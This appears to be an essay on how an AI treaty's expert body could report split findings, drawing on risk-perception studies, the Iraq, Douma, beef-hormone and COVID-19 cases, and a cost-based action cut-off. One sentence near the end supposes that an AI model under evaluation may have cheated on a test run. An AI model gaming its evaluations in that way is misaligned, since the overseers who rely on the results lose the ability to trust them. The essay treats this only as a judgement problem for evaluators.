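Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, even though they were educated people who worked on climate policy. The researchers had to rescale the other answers. If a finding requires officials to combine several probabilities, the expert body should do the arithmetic for them.

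### Insurers with two advisers who disagree

Experts who disagree can give a government either one wide range that they all accept or separate estimates that conflict. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) tested this difference in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* with 80 employees of US insurance companies, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. The participants priced flood, hurricane and fire cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if damaged, with advice from two risk-modelling firms on the yearly probability of damage.

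In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both said somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. Each insurer saw all three versions, each for a different hazard.

Compared with when both firms said 1%, insurers charged on average 25% more for a year's cover when both gave the same range, and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Insurers seem to want extra money for taking on a risk of uncertain size, but averaging could also explain much of the increase. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and expect to pay out $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, which is also 25% more.

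Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but the average loss of $1,125 in the accepted version of their paper removes only half of the difference. The median premiums rose by at least 50%, which is better evidence that insurers charged for the doubt itself.

Insurers showed little sign of objecting more to open conflict than to a shared range. Across the three hazards, premiums were only 4.5% higher when the firms conflicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For fire, insurers charged 8.3% less under conflict. Earlier experiments that Cabantous and colleagues cite, including one with French actuaries, had suggested that people prefer advisers who agree on a vague estimate to advisers who give precise but conflicting ones.

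When the firms advising them disagreed about fires, insurers charged less than when both firms gave the same range, but they thought worse of the firms. The share who agreed that both firms had done their work very well fell from 58% when the firms gave the same figure to 20% when they conflicted, and the share who thought at least one had done poor work rose from 15% to 44%. For floods and hurricanes, the same changes in opinion were smaller and not statistically significant.

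The researchers suggest that expectations explain this. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so two competent firms should reach the same number. Only 20% of insurers found nothing unusual about conflicting fire estimates, compared with 70% for agreeing ones. Hurricanes are harder to model, and insurers may be used to disagreement about them.

Governments might respond to AI experts in a similar way. They may expect experts to disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and not think less of them for it. But if the experts disagreed about something that sounds easy to check, such as whether a model finished a task without help, officials might conclude that somebody was incompetent. An expert body could prevent this by explaining in the finding why careful people disagreed, for example that the test records did not show where the model had found the answer.

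### Does open dissent weaken support for action?

The studies of how dissent affects support for policy concern the public. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) report a survey experiment that varied the degree of scientific certainty. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy, an effect that Dang concedes. This gives a state another reason to arrange a tactical dissent.

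Telling people that scientists agree seems to have the opposite effect. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested messages about scientific agreement on 1,104 Americans. Raising people's estimate of the agreement strengthened their belief that climate change is happening. A survey from March 2012 also found that Americans who saw more scientific agreement were more likely to support climate policy, but it could not show whether one view caused the other. Some people may have formed their views on climate policy first and then judged how much scientists agreed to fit those views. McCright and his co-authors (2013) found that people's politics influenced how much agreement they thought there was.

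These studies don't show that a body should hide its disagreements. If dissent gives readers a good reason to think a danger less probable, their support for costly action should fall. The question for a treaty is whether support falls too far. To answer it, researchers would have to compare readers' reactions with the change that Bayes' rule would justify.

The effect may also be smaller for AI than in the climate studies. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing warming, and much of the public has heard this, so dissent stands out. People who already expect AI experts to disagree might pay less attention to another dissenter. Unlike survey respondents, ministers can also ask their own scientists to examine the dissent before they decide.

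Openness can also raise trust while reducing willingness to act. Juanchich and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Petersen, Bor and colleagues in which transparency about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines increased trust but lowered acceptance of the vaccines. In another study they cite, by Steijaert, Schaap and Riet, communicating uncertainty increased both trust in scientists and people's intention to donate. The effect on action probably depends on whether the information makes the action itself look worse, as a vaccine's negative features do.

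Clearer language does not necessarily lead to action. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (2025) found that rewording climate jargon helped people understand some of the concepts better but did not make them more willing to behave sustainably. Jargon is a different problem from probability, so the study is only indirect evidence about how governments would respond to a clearer finding.

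### Trying out formats on officials

A treaty body could test its formats on government officials before issuing a real finding. It might use the invented case of the company network, where seven experts gave probabilities from 40% to 90%. Some officials would read only that a crossing is "likely", others would read "likely (66–100%)", and others would see a chart of all seven estimates with the minority's reasons.

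The body should measure understanding, trust and action separately. To check understanding, it could ask officials what probability the experts gave and how many disagreed. To check trust, it could ask whether the experts seemed competent and whether they seemed honest, since the insurers' answers suggest that disagreement can make an adviser seem less competent.

A format that makes officials act more often is not necessarily better, so the test could give each official a cut-off for acting. Given a finding of 73%, an official told to act at 60% or above should act, and one told to act at 85% or above should wait. The best format would be the one with which the most officials made the choice that matched their cut-off. This would show whether a format helps governments apply their own standards, without favouring formats that push them towards one answer.

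Finding enough officials would be hard. Suppose the body wanted to detect an improvement as large as the one in Illinois, where numbers reduced misreadings from 53% to 41%. If each official read one finding in one format, then for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, the body would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.41 × 0.59) / (0.53 − 0.41)² ≈ 270

officials for each format. Comparing two formats would take about 540, more than twice as many policymakers as Bosetti and colleagues interviewed in Paris.

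The body could test fewer officials if each one read several findings about different invented models, with the formats in random order. It could then compare each official's answers across formats, which would keep differences between cautious and bold readers from affecting the comparison. Officials might guess the test's purpose and read more carefully than usual, so every format would probably perform better in the test than in a busy ministry. A format that confused officials even then would be unsuitable for a real finding.

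## What have governments done with split technical findings?

Governments have already had to act on technical findings when the experts who produced them disagreed. Four such cases, none involving AI, have unusually full public records: US intelligence on Iraq in 2002, a chemical attack in Syria, hormones in beef, and the origin of COVID-19.

### The aluminium tubes

In September 2002, while the Bush administration was making its public case for war, senators asked the US intelligence agencies for a joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, known as a National Intelligence Estimate. These estimates commonly take months, but the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the agencies finished this one in weeks.

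The agencies disagreed most about whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and whether it wanted certain high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the declassified judgements, in which the agencies gave three different pairs of answers to these two questions.

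| | Has Iraq restarted the programme? | Are the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Yes | Probably not |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | The evidence is inadequate | Far more likely for something else, probably artillery rockets |

The number of agencies on each side was a poor guide to the second question. The State Department's bureau said it accepted the judgement of the Energy Department's technical experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, so "most agencies" had outvoted the specialists the bureau trusted most. The two dissents were also not fully independent, because the bureau's relied partly on the Energy Department's. The bureau added its own reasons, citing the very large quantities Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes, and its unusually small effort to hide the purchase.

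The classified estimate presented the disagreement fairly well. The agencies put the dissents in the key judgements, where a busy reader would see them, and named who held each view. The State Department's bureau explained its reasons at some length.

The list of confidence levels was worse. In it, the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its "chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs". This statement covered four subjects but did not mention the dissent of the State Department's bureau, which found the evidence on one of them inadequate. An AI expert body should rate each ability separately. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake by writing that it has high confidence in a model's "dangerous cyber and biological abilities" when its members agree only about the cyber ones.

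### How the dissents disappeared from the public version

The CIA released an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. According to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004), it was the only comprehensive assessment of those weapons that the public saw before the war.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two versions and found that the public one did not mention the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force or the State Department's bureau. It used phrases such as "most analysts assess" instead. The white paper did state that some specialists thought Iraq probably wanted the tubes for conventional weapons. But whole government departments disagreed, and a reader may take "some" to mean a few individuals.

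The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the changes in a 511-page report in July 2004. The Los Angeles Times describes several of them.

| Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We assess" that Iraq has begun making chemical weapons again | The same claim, without "we assess" |
| Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly 500, "although we have little specific information" | Iraq probably has a few hundred metric tons |
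| Iraq is developing drones probably meant to deliver biological agents, but the Air Force's director of intelligence disagrees | The Air Force's disagreement is missing |
| Iraq could deliver biological agents by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, with the added words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

The Air Force had primary responsibility for analysing drone technology, so this cut, like the one on the tubes, removed the view of the people best placed to know.

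Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed "we assess" as a matter of style, because the white paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer made sense. That explanation is plausible for a single phrase, but nobody could explain who had added the words about the US homeland. Careless editing would also have weakened some claims and strengthened others, but the committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq look more dangerous.

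This happened partly because of how officials put the document together. They began a white paper for the National Security Council in May 2002 and later merged it with declassified parts of the estimate. An expert body runs the same risk if it starts drafting its public summary before its members have finished the finding.

President Bush cited the drones in a televised speech before Congress authorised the use of force that October, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Secretary of State Colin Powell discussed the drones at the United Nations the following February, and the invasion began in March 2003. Investigators later found no restarted nuclear programme and no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

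Some decision-makers had access to the dissents. George Tenet, the CIA director, said that "alternative views were shared" with the administration after the agencies drafted the estimate, according to a newspaper investigation reposted by PeaceLink as *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004). Members of Congress could also read the classified version, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. Omitting the dissents from the white paper therefore mattered most for the public and for any legislator who relied on the public version.

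It is hard to say whether a more honest white paper would have changed the vote. The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium but still thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, so a legislator could have accepted its dissent and voted for war. No agency dissented in the key judgements from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, and publishing minority views can't help when all the experts make the same mistake. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

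The committee handled its own split better. Its members agreed about the intelligence failures but not about whether the White House had pressured analysts, and the Democrats stated their "major disagreement" openly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. In 2008, five years too late to affect the decision, the committee concluded that several of the administration's claims had gone beyond the intelligence available at the time, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

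An AI treaty would probably also need classified and public versions of its expert report, because the full report could contain instructions for a cyberattack. The treaty's expert body could guard against what happened in 2002 by letting dissenters approve every summary of their view, and by publishing the vote and confidence levels unchanged even where it has to remove technical details.

### Douma: one published conclusion

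On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus, in what appeared to be a gas attack. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets a week later, according to Baladi News' *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, did not reach the site until two weeks after the attack. The three governments therefore acted before there were any findings for experts to disagree about.

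The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria had to establish whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but it had no mandate to name the culprit (DW, *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria*, 2019). In March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used such a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It published this conclusion without a minority view.

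Two months later, a group of academics who doubted the attack published a leaked paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson argued that the two gas cylinders found at the scene, one on a bed and one on a balcony, had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. That autumn Brendan Whelan, a former inspector who had written most of the mission's first draft, took his complaints to a panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks then published internal emails and documents.

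Whelan (2026) claims that the final report left out two important pieces of evidence. He says that German toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 of the deaths, and that samples from the scene contained certain chlorinated chemicals only at levels expected in the natural environment. He writes that he was objecting to how the OPCW had handled the evidence, and was not necessarily denying that an attack took place.

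His critics agree with him on that last point. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), which is hostile to both inspectors, notes that Whelan's draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack. His supporters still treated the unpublished draft as proof of a hoax. That would have been harder if the OPCW had published his doubts in his own words.

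### How the OPCW answered the dissenters

In *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019), the head of the OPCW, Fernando Arias, replied to the first leak. He said the mission had considered "diverse views", and that three outside experts had analysed the ballistics independently, with different methods, and reached the same conclusions. He also said Henderson's paper pointed towards who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, so he had told Henderson to pass it to a new team that would investigate that question.

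The argument about the mandate is the weaker of the two. Whether a cylinder fell from the sky helps establish whether there was an attack, as well as who carried it out, and the mission's own report included conclusions about the ballistics. The agreement of three independent experts is much better evidence, but outsiders had to take it largely on trust because the OPCW kept the experts' identities secret to protect them from interference.

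The OPCW published its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* in February 2020. The investigators found that both men had disclosed confidential information, but they had too little evidence to say who had given Henderson's paper to the website. They also explained why the men's views deserved little weight. Henderson was never a member of the mission and had not seen its witness interviews, laboratory results or outside assessments of the cylinders. Whelan had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training to go into the field. He had agreed in writing to an interim report, and he left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

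Some of this is relevant, because an engineer who has not read the other engineers' work can easily go wrong. But most of it concerns the dissenters rather than their arguments. Neither the 2019 remarks nor the 2020 report mentions the toxicologists, so governments could not learn from either one why the mission had set the toxicologists' opinion aside.

The OPCW examined the rival explanations more fully in a later report. Its Investigation and Identification Team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name (OPCW (2023)). The team spent two years on the case and considered a range of scenarios. It rejected Syria's claim that somebody had staged the scene with bodies from elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly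 chlorine attack*.

This is the strongest published evidence against Henderson's theory, although it came from the organisation he had accused, almost five years after the attack. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Syrians for Truth and Justice's *The 3rd Report of the OPCW Confirms the Government's Use of Chlorine* (2023) points out that the team establishes facts but has no power to make a final ruling that a state broke the treaty.

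### What states did with the Douma dispute

Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, made the most use of the dissent. It may have had Henderson's paper before the leak, since Al-Bab reports that a Russian letter sent weeks earlier, in April 2019, made strikingly similar points about the cylinders. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW cited the affair as evidence of suppressed information and possible serious misconduct (United Nations (2020)). In April 2020 Syria sent the OPCW a list of formal questions about its leak inquiry and asked it to publish them (OPCW (2020)).

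After the attribution report, the governments that had bombed Syria in 2018 and the government that had defended it kept the positions they had taken before the inspectors arrived. When the findings reached the Security Council in February 2023, one delegation refused to question the head of the team that wrote the report and urged other members to refuse too. France called the report serious and detailed and asked for him to be heard (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2023).

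Other states could still act on evidence outside the dispute over Douma. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights over its repeated use of poison gas. By then the attribution team had blamed Syria's air force for attacks in other towns but had not yet reported on Douma. The members restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government took over and began to cooperate (Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). An AI treaty body with several findings on a developer's models would likewise be less affected by a dispute over any one of them.

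The OPCW's dispute with its inspectors outlasted the dispute over the evidence. In late 2025 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at international bodies, set aside the OPCW's sanctions against Whelan. It awarded him €20,000 in damages because the OPCW had denied him due process. The tribunal did not decide who was right about Douma, as even Almassian acknowledges in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, though supporters celebrated the ruling as a vindication. Whelan also quotes an internal email, which the OPCW gave to the tribunal, passing on Arias's instruction "to not engage with this person". Whelan is a party to the dispute, but if his quotation is accurate, the OPCW stopped him from raising his concerns internally before it punished him for raising them elsewhere.

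A rule that members may publish minority views would not have been enough here, because Henderson was not a member of the mission and Whelan had left before it finished. Under an AI treaty, staff or contractors may run the tests while the members only review the results, and a tester's contract may end before the finding is published. The right to file a written dissent should therefore cover everyone who did substantial work on the evidence, and should last until publication. The body could remove secret details from a dissent, but it should answer the remaining argument in print. Under these rules, Russia could still have quoted the dissenters, but other governments would have had a published dissent and reply, which are better sources than a leaked document and a report on the man who wrote it.

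### Beef hormones: when may a government follow the minority?

In the Iraq and Syria cases, the dissenters wanted more caution about assigning blame. In the beef dispute, a government relied on a minority scientific view to keep a restriction.

Since 1989 the European Communities, the EU's forerunner in trade matters, had banned imports of meat from cattle raised with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used these hormones, complained to the World Trade Organization. WTO members may restrict food to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a risk assessment. The legal question was whether Europe had done so.

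Most of the scientific evidence did not support Europe's position. The expert committee that advises Codex, the international body for food standards, considered the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. Even so, governments had adopted standards for five of the hormones in 1995 by only 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The WTO panel asked several scientists for their individual opinions and published their written answers and a transcript of their meeting, so readers could see who disagreed and how each scientist replied to the others.

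One of the experts, George Lucier, disagreed with the rest and estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating meat with added oestrogen.

In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body accepted that a government could depart from mainstream scientific opinion and act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially if the risk was life-threatening and seemed imminent. Europe still lost, partly because the expert it relied on, Lucier, had not researched hormone residues in meat. The Appellate Body held that his single estimate could not outweigh studies that had examined those residues. Europe's other evidence covered the general cancer risks of hormones, not residues in meat.

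The dissent was therefore admissible but inadequate. An AI expert's general view that language models are dangerous, or harmless, would also be inadequate if tests of the particular model contradicted it.

Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed extra duties on European goods. The American duties were worth about $117 million a year. The European Commission paid for 17 new studies. In 2003 Europe banned one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanently, saying it could cause cancer, and the other five provisionally. It then argued that the duties had to end because it now had a proper risk assessment.

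The Appellate Body set out a fuller test in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008). A panel should not decide for itself which scientists are right. It should:

- identify the science on which the government relied
- check that this science comes from a qualified and respected source, and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate by the standards of its own field
- check that the government's reasoning from the science is objective and coherent
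- check that the results give sufficient support to the measure.

A scientific view can pass review even if only a small minority of experts hold it. The panel in this case erred by, in effect, surveying its experts on whether most of them, or those who had argued most thoroughly, agreed with Europe. The Appellate Body also objected to two of the experts because they had taken part in the international assessments that Europe was contesting and so would have been judging their own work. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because the few people qualified to review a split finding may have helped build the tests behind it.

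The ruling also limited what a government can claim from a disagreement. WTO law allows a provisional ban only when the scientific evidence is "insufficient", and neither controversy among scientists nor the possibility of more research makes it so by itself. Respected new evidence that puts earlier conclusions in doubt may be enough, even if it does not overturn them completely. Under the same reasoning, a state that wanted to delay its duties under an AI treaty by asking for another test could not justify the delay just by showing that experts disagree or that more research is possible.

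The Appellate Body never ruled on whether the new ban was lawful, because it found that it could not finish the analysis itself. It told the parties to start another case, but they made a deal in 2009 instead. Europe kept its ban and gave duty-free access to a quota of beef from untreated cattle, and the United States ended its extra duties two years later. After more than a decade of litigation, neither side had accepted the other's science, and the deal did not require them to.

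Europe banned the hormones before it commissioned most of the research it later relied on. The WTO's test does not cover whether a government commissioned research to justify an existing ban. Perhaps it doesn't have to, because whether a study meets scientific standards doesn't depend on why it was commissioned.

Applying the test to AI has one serious difficulty. WTO law here protects a government that wants to be more careful than most scientists think necessary, and a mistake mainly harms exporters and that government's own consumers. Under an AI treaty, a government might instead cite a respectable minority of scientists to avoid restraining a company at home. If that minority were wrong, people in other countries could be harmed. The hormones rulings do not settle whether the same tolerance should apply in that case.

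### COVID-19: publishing each agency's view

In May 2021, President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people. The two main explanations were contact with an infected animal and an incident related to laboratory research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases.

The agencies disagreed, and this time the public summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence listed how many agencies favoured each explanation and how confident they were. Their assessments have since changed.

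| Date | Animal contact | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other |
| January 2025, after the CIA's announcement | No change announced | CIA joins the FBI and the Department of Energy, low confidence | One agency |

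The 2021 summary had several strengths that the Iraq white paper lacked. It recorded what the agencies agreed on, including that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. It attributed the split mainly to differences in how the agencies weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications, and to gaps in both. It also listed evidence that would help resolve the disagreement, such as clinical samples and data on the earliest cases, most of which only China could provide.

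Intelligence agencies use "low confidence" to mean that the information is thin, fragmentary or hard to corroborate. Like the IPCC's confidence levels, the phrase does not show how probable they think their answer is. The agencies' five "low" judgements on one side and one "moderate" on the other therefore cannot be combined into a probability.

*Die Zeit* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had, in 2020, put the chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%, and that successive governments had kept the assessment secret. Readers can't tell whether this estimate is far more extreme than the CIA's "low confidence" judgment, because the German figure is a probability, while the CIA's phrase describes the strength of the evidence.

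The change in the count was also easy to misread. According to the 2023 report, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident "for different reasons". Together, those reasons would make a stronger case if they were independent and each agency accepted the other's, but the second vote would add much less if each agency found the other's reasons unconvincing. The public report did not give enough detail to show which was true.

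Officials said at the time that the CIA's move in January 2025 came from analysts reconsidering existing intelligence, not from new intelligence. The review had begun under the previous administration. A new director, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, released the result within days of taking office. The CIA said that both explanations remained plausible. Analysts may well improve a judgement by rethinking old evidence, but readers need to know which argument changed their minds. An AI expert body that revised a finding without a new test should have to publish each member's reason for changing their view.

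### The WHO group's open disagreement

In a preliminary report in June 2022, the World Health Organization's 27-member advisory group on the origins of new pathogens recommended further investigation of several possibilities, including a laboratory incident. A short footnote named three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, who opposed including the laboratory incident because they saw no new evidence for it. This let readers judge the objection and who had made it.

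In its main report, published in June 2025, the group concluded that the weight of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, either directly from bats or through another species. The group said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory incident, because China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the laboratories' work and safety procedures. The Associated Press reported that one member resigned that week and three others asked the group to remove their names from the report.

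When a member leaves a group, a government can see that the member disagreed, but not which sentence the member rejected or whether the member wanted the report to say more or less about laboratories. The three who dissented in 2022 gave more information in a single footnote.

In March 2023, both chambers of the US Congress voted without opposition to make the administration declassify information about the Wuhan laboratory, which was a reasonable response to a split over thin evidence. In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. US agencies had carefully published their disagreement, but the page, which was the version most people would see, gave no sign that several agencies had concluded the opposite or that the CIA had only low confidence in its view.

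Some sensible measures don't depend on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A 20% chance that it did is already a strong reason to tighten laboratory safety, and a government that puts the chance at 80% still has good reason to watch markets that sell live animals. The same may often be true of AI. If experts are split over whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a government can still require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

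### What the cases can and cannot tell a treaty body

Dissent disappeared at a different stage in each case. Officials dropped the Iraq dissents when they wrote the summary. The Douma mission published no dissenting views, so these came out through leaks, and hostile governments got to explain them. The agencies that studied COVID-19 published their disagreement, but the White House later simplified it. A good rule for writing the finding would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the summary, the press release and the minister's speech also need to match the finding.

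In three of the cases, the policy also came before the finding meant to inform it. The Bush administration was arguing for war before the agencies wrote their estimate. Western governments bombed Syria before the inspectors arrived, while Russia and Syria denied the attack from the start. Europe adopted its hormone ban before most of the supporting evidence existed. These governments looked for whichever expert view suited them, majority or minority. The hormones dispute went better in one respect because an outside body could ask whether the minority's science was sound enough to support the policy.

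These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show which format works best. A case where experts disagreed quietly and ministers acted sensibly would leave fewer leaks, lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries, which makes it less likely to appear here. The cases also differ in much more than format, since one led to a war and another to a beef quota. There is also no way to test whether events would have gone differently if the October 2002 white paper had printed the Energy Department's dissent on its first page.

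## How can a treaty tie a split finding to a decision?

The parties to an AI treaty could agree, before they are arguing about a particular model, how likely it must be that a model has crossed a capability threshold for them to act. This would make it harder for governments to pick whichever expert view suits them.

### Deriving the action cut-off

A state that acts when the model has not crossed the threshold pays for a false alarm, for instance in lost work at the company and delays to useful products. Call this cost C_false. A state that waits when the model has crossed suffers harm that action would have prevented. Call this cost C_missed. If p is the probability of a crossing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is therefore cheaper when

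p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

The right-hand side is the action cut-off. It depends only on how bad a missed crossing is relative to a false alarm, so a minister doesn't have to put a monetary value on a pandemic. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20%, and if a missed crossing is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%.

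C_missed includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If a rival developer is about to release a similar model, halting this one might prevent only half as much harm as the state had assumed. A missed crossing would then count as twice as bad as a false alarm instead of four times as bad, and the cut-off would rise from 20% to 33%.

### Nine experts and four answers

In an invented panel of nine experts, six put the probability of a crossing at 10% and three put it at 80%. A state with a cut-off of 20% asks the panel for its finding.

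| How the panel reports | Result | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6–3 for "not crossed" | Waits |
| Median | 10% | Waits |
| Log-odds mean | 27% | Acts |
| Arithmetic mean | 33% | Acts |

The evidence, the experts' opinions and the state's priorities are the same in every row, so the choice of format alone reverses the decision.

States with other priorities would respond differently to the same panel.

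| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with a false alarm | Cut-off | Median of 10% | Log-odds mean of 27% | Arithmetic mean of 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| The same | 50% | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 2.5 times as much | 29% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 4 times as much | 20% | Wait | Act | Act |
| 19 times as much | 5% | Act | Act | Act |

A state that hosts the developer might be in the top row, because a false alarm would hurt its economy. A neighbour with no AI industry might be in the bottom row. The panel's choice of average doesn't matter to either of them, because it matters only to states for which a missed crossing is between two and nine times as bad as a false alarm.

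Those states have a good argument for using the arithmetic mean. If a government has no reason to trust one expert more than another, it can calculate the expected loss from waiting under each expert's estimate and average the nine results. That average equals the arithmetic mean of the estimates multiplied by C_missed. The median is harder for one insincere member to manipulate, but in this panel it would stay at 10% even if the three worried experts were 99% sure.

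A majority vote has the same weakness, because with an odd number of voters it amounts to comparing the median with a cut-off. If the panel voted on whether the probability exceeds 20% instead of on whether the model has "crossed", the result would still be 6–3 against. If treaty drafters require a vote but want a worried minority to count, they can lower the number of votes needed. Requiring only three votes out of nine would trigger action here.

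### The value judgement inside a yes or no

Each voting member has to decide how probable a crossing must be before voting "crossed". The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

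The cut-off formula can reveal a judgement of this kind. In an earlier example, two experts both put the chance that a model can copy itself at 70%, but one wrote "crossed" and the other "not shown". If the second expert was applying a consistent standard, that standard was above 70%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is more than 2.3 times as bad as a missed crossing. A government might strongly disagree with that assumption, but it could not tell from the words "not shown" that the finding relied on it.

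Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He would say that to report 33%, an expert must accept that 33% is the right number, which again requires deciding whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that such judgements also affect the data. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about how many tumours were on the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Someone who fears missing a cancer risk more than needless regulation has more reason to count a borderline growth as a tumour.

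AI evaluators make similar judgements when they decide whether a suspicious run involved cheating. Reporting a probability therefore removes the largest value judgement from the finding but leaves smaller ones in the evidence. An expert body can address many of these by counting the borderline cases both ways and showing whether the probability changes much.

### Who decides when the experts split?

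In the fastest design, the experts' verdict triggers the treaty's duties directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends something close to this. If AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, determine that a model poses "unacceptable risk", states should make sure its developer pauses work on it. To call a risk "unacceptable", the institutes must judge both how probable the harm is and how much risk a society should bear, so they would be making Rudner's value judgement on behalf of every state. Such a treaty would also have to specify what happens when one country's institute finds the risk unacceptable and another's does not.

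Governments may refuse to give up this much control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would loosen limits on AI training. States might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious than it is. Finke expects them to see the arrangement as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join. States would probably also resist a council that could tighten limits.

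The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates the analysis from the decision. A data centre in Vienna collects seismic and other signals from monitoring stations around the world and sends its analysis to states. It can screen out events that look natural, but under the treaty, states make the final judgement about what happened. Any state may request an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas under the Stockholm Convention's rules an abstention makes a recommendation easier to pass. The data centre already operates, but the treaty has never entered into force, so no council has yet voted on a disputed event.

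Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. An evenly divided council would therefore stop an inspection under the test ban treaty but not under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An AI treaty could copy the test ban treaty's division of labour, but its experts would have to interpret more of the evidence. Many governments have seismologists who can interpret the seismic data collected under that treaty, but far fewer could work out from raw test records whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen. If the expert body sent only data, most states would have to rely on a few AI powers to analyse it, so the body should also send probabilities and reasons.

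### What the draft AI agreements say

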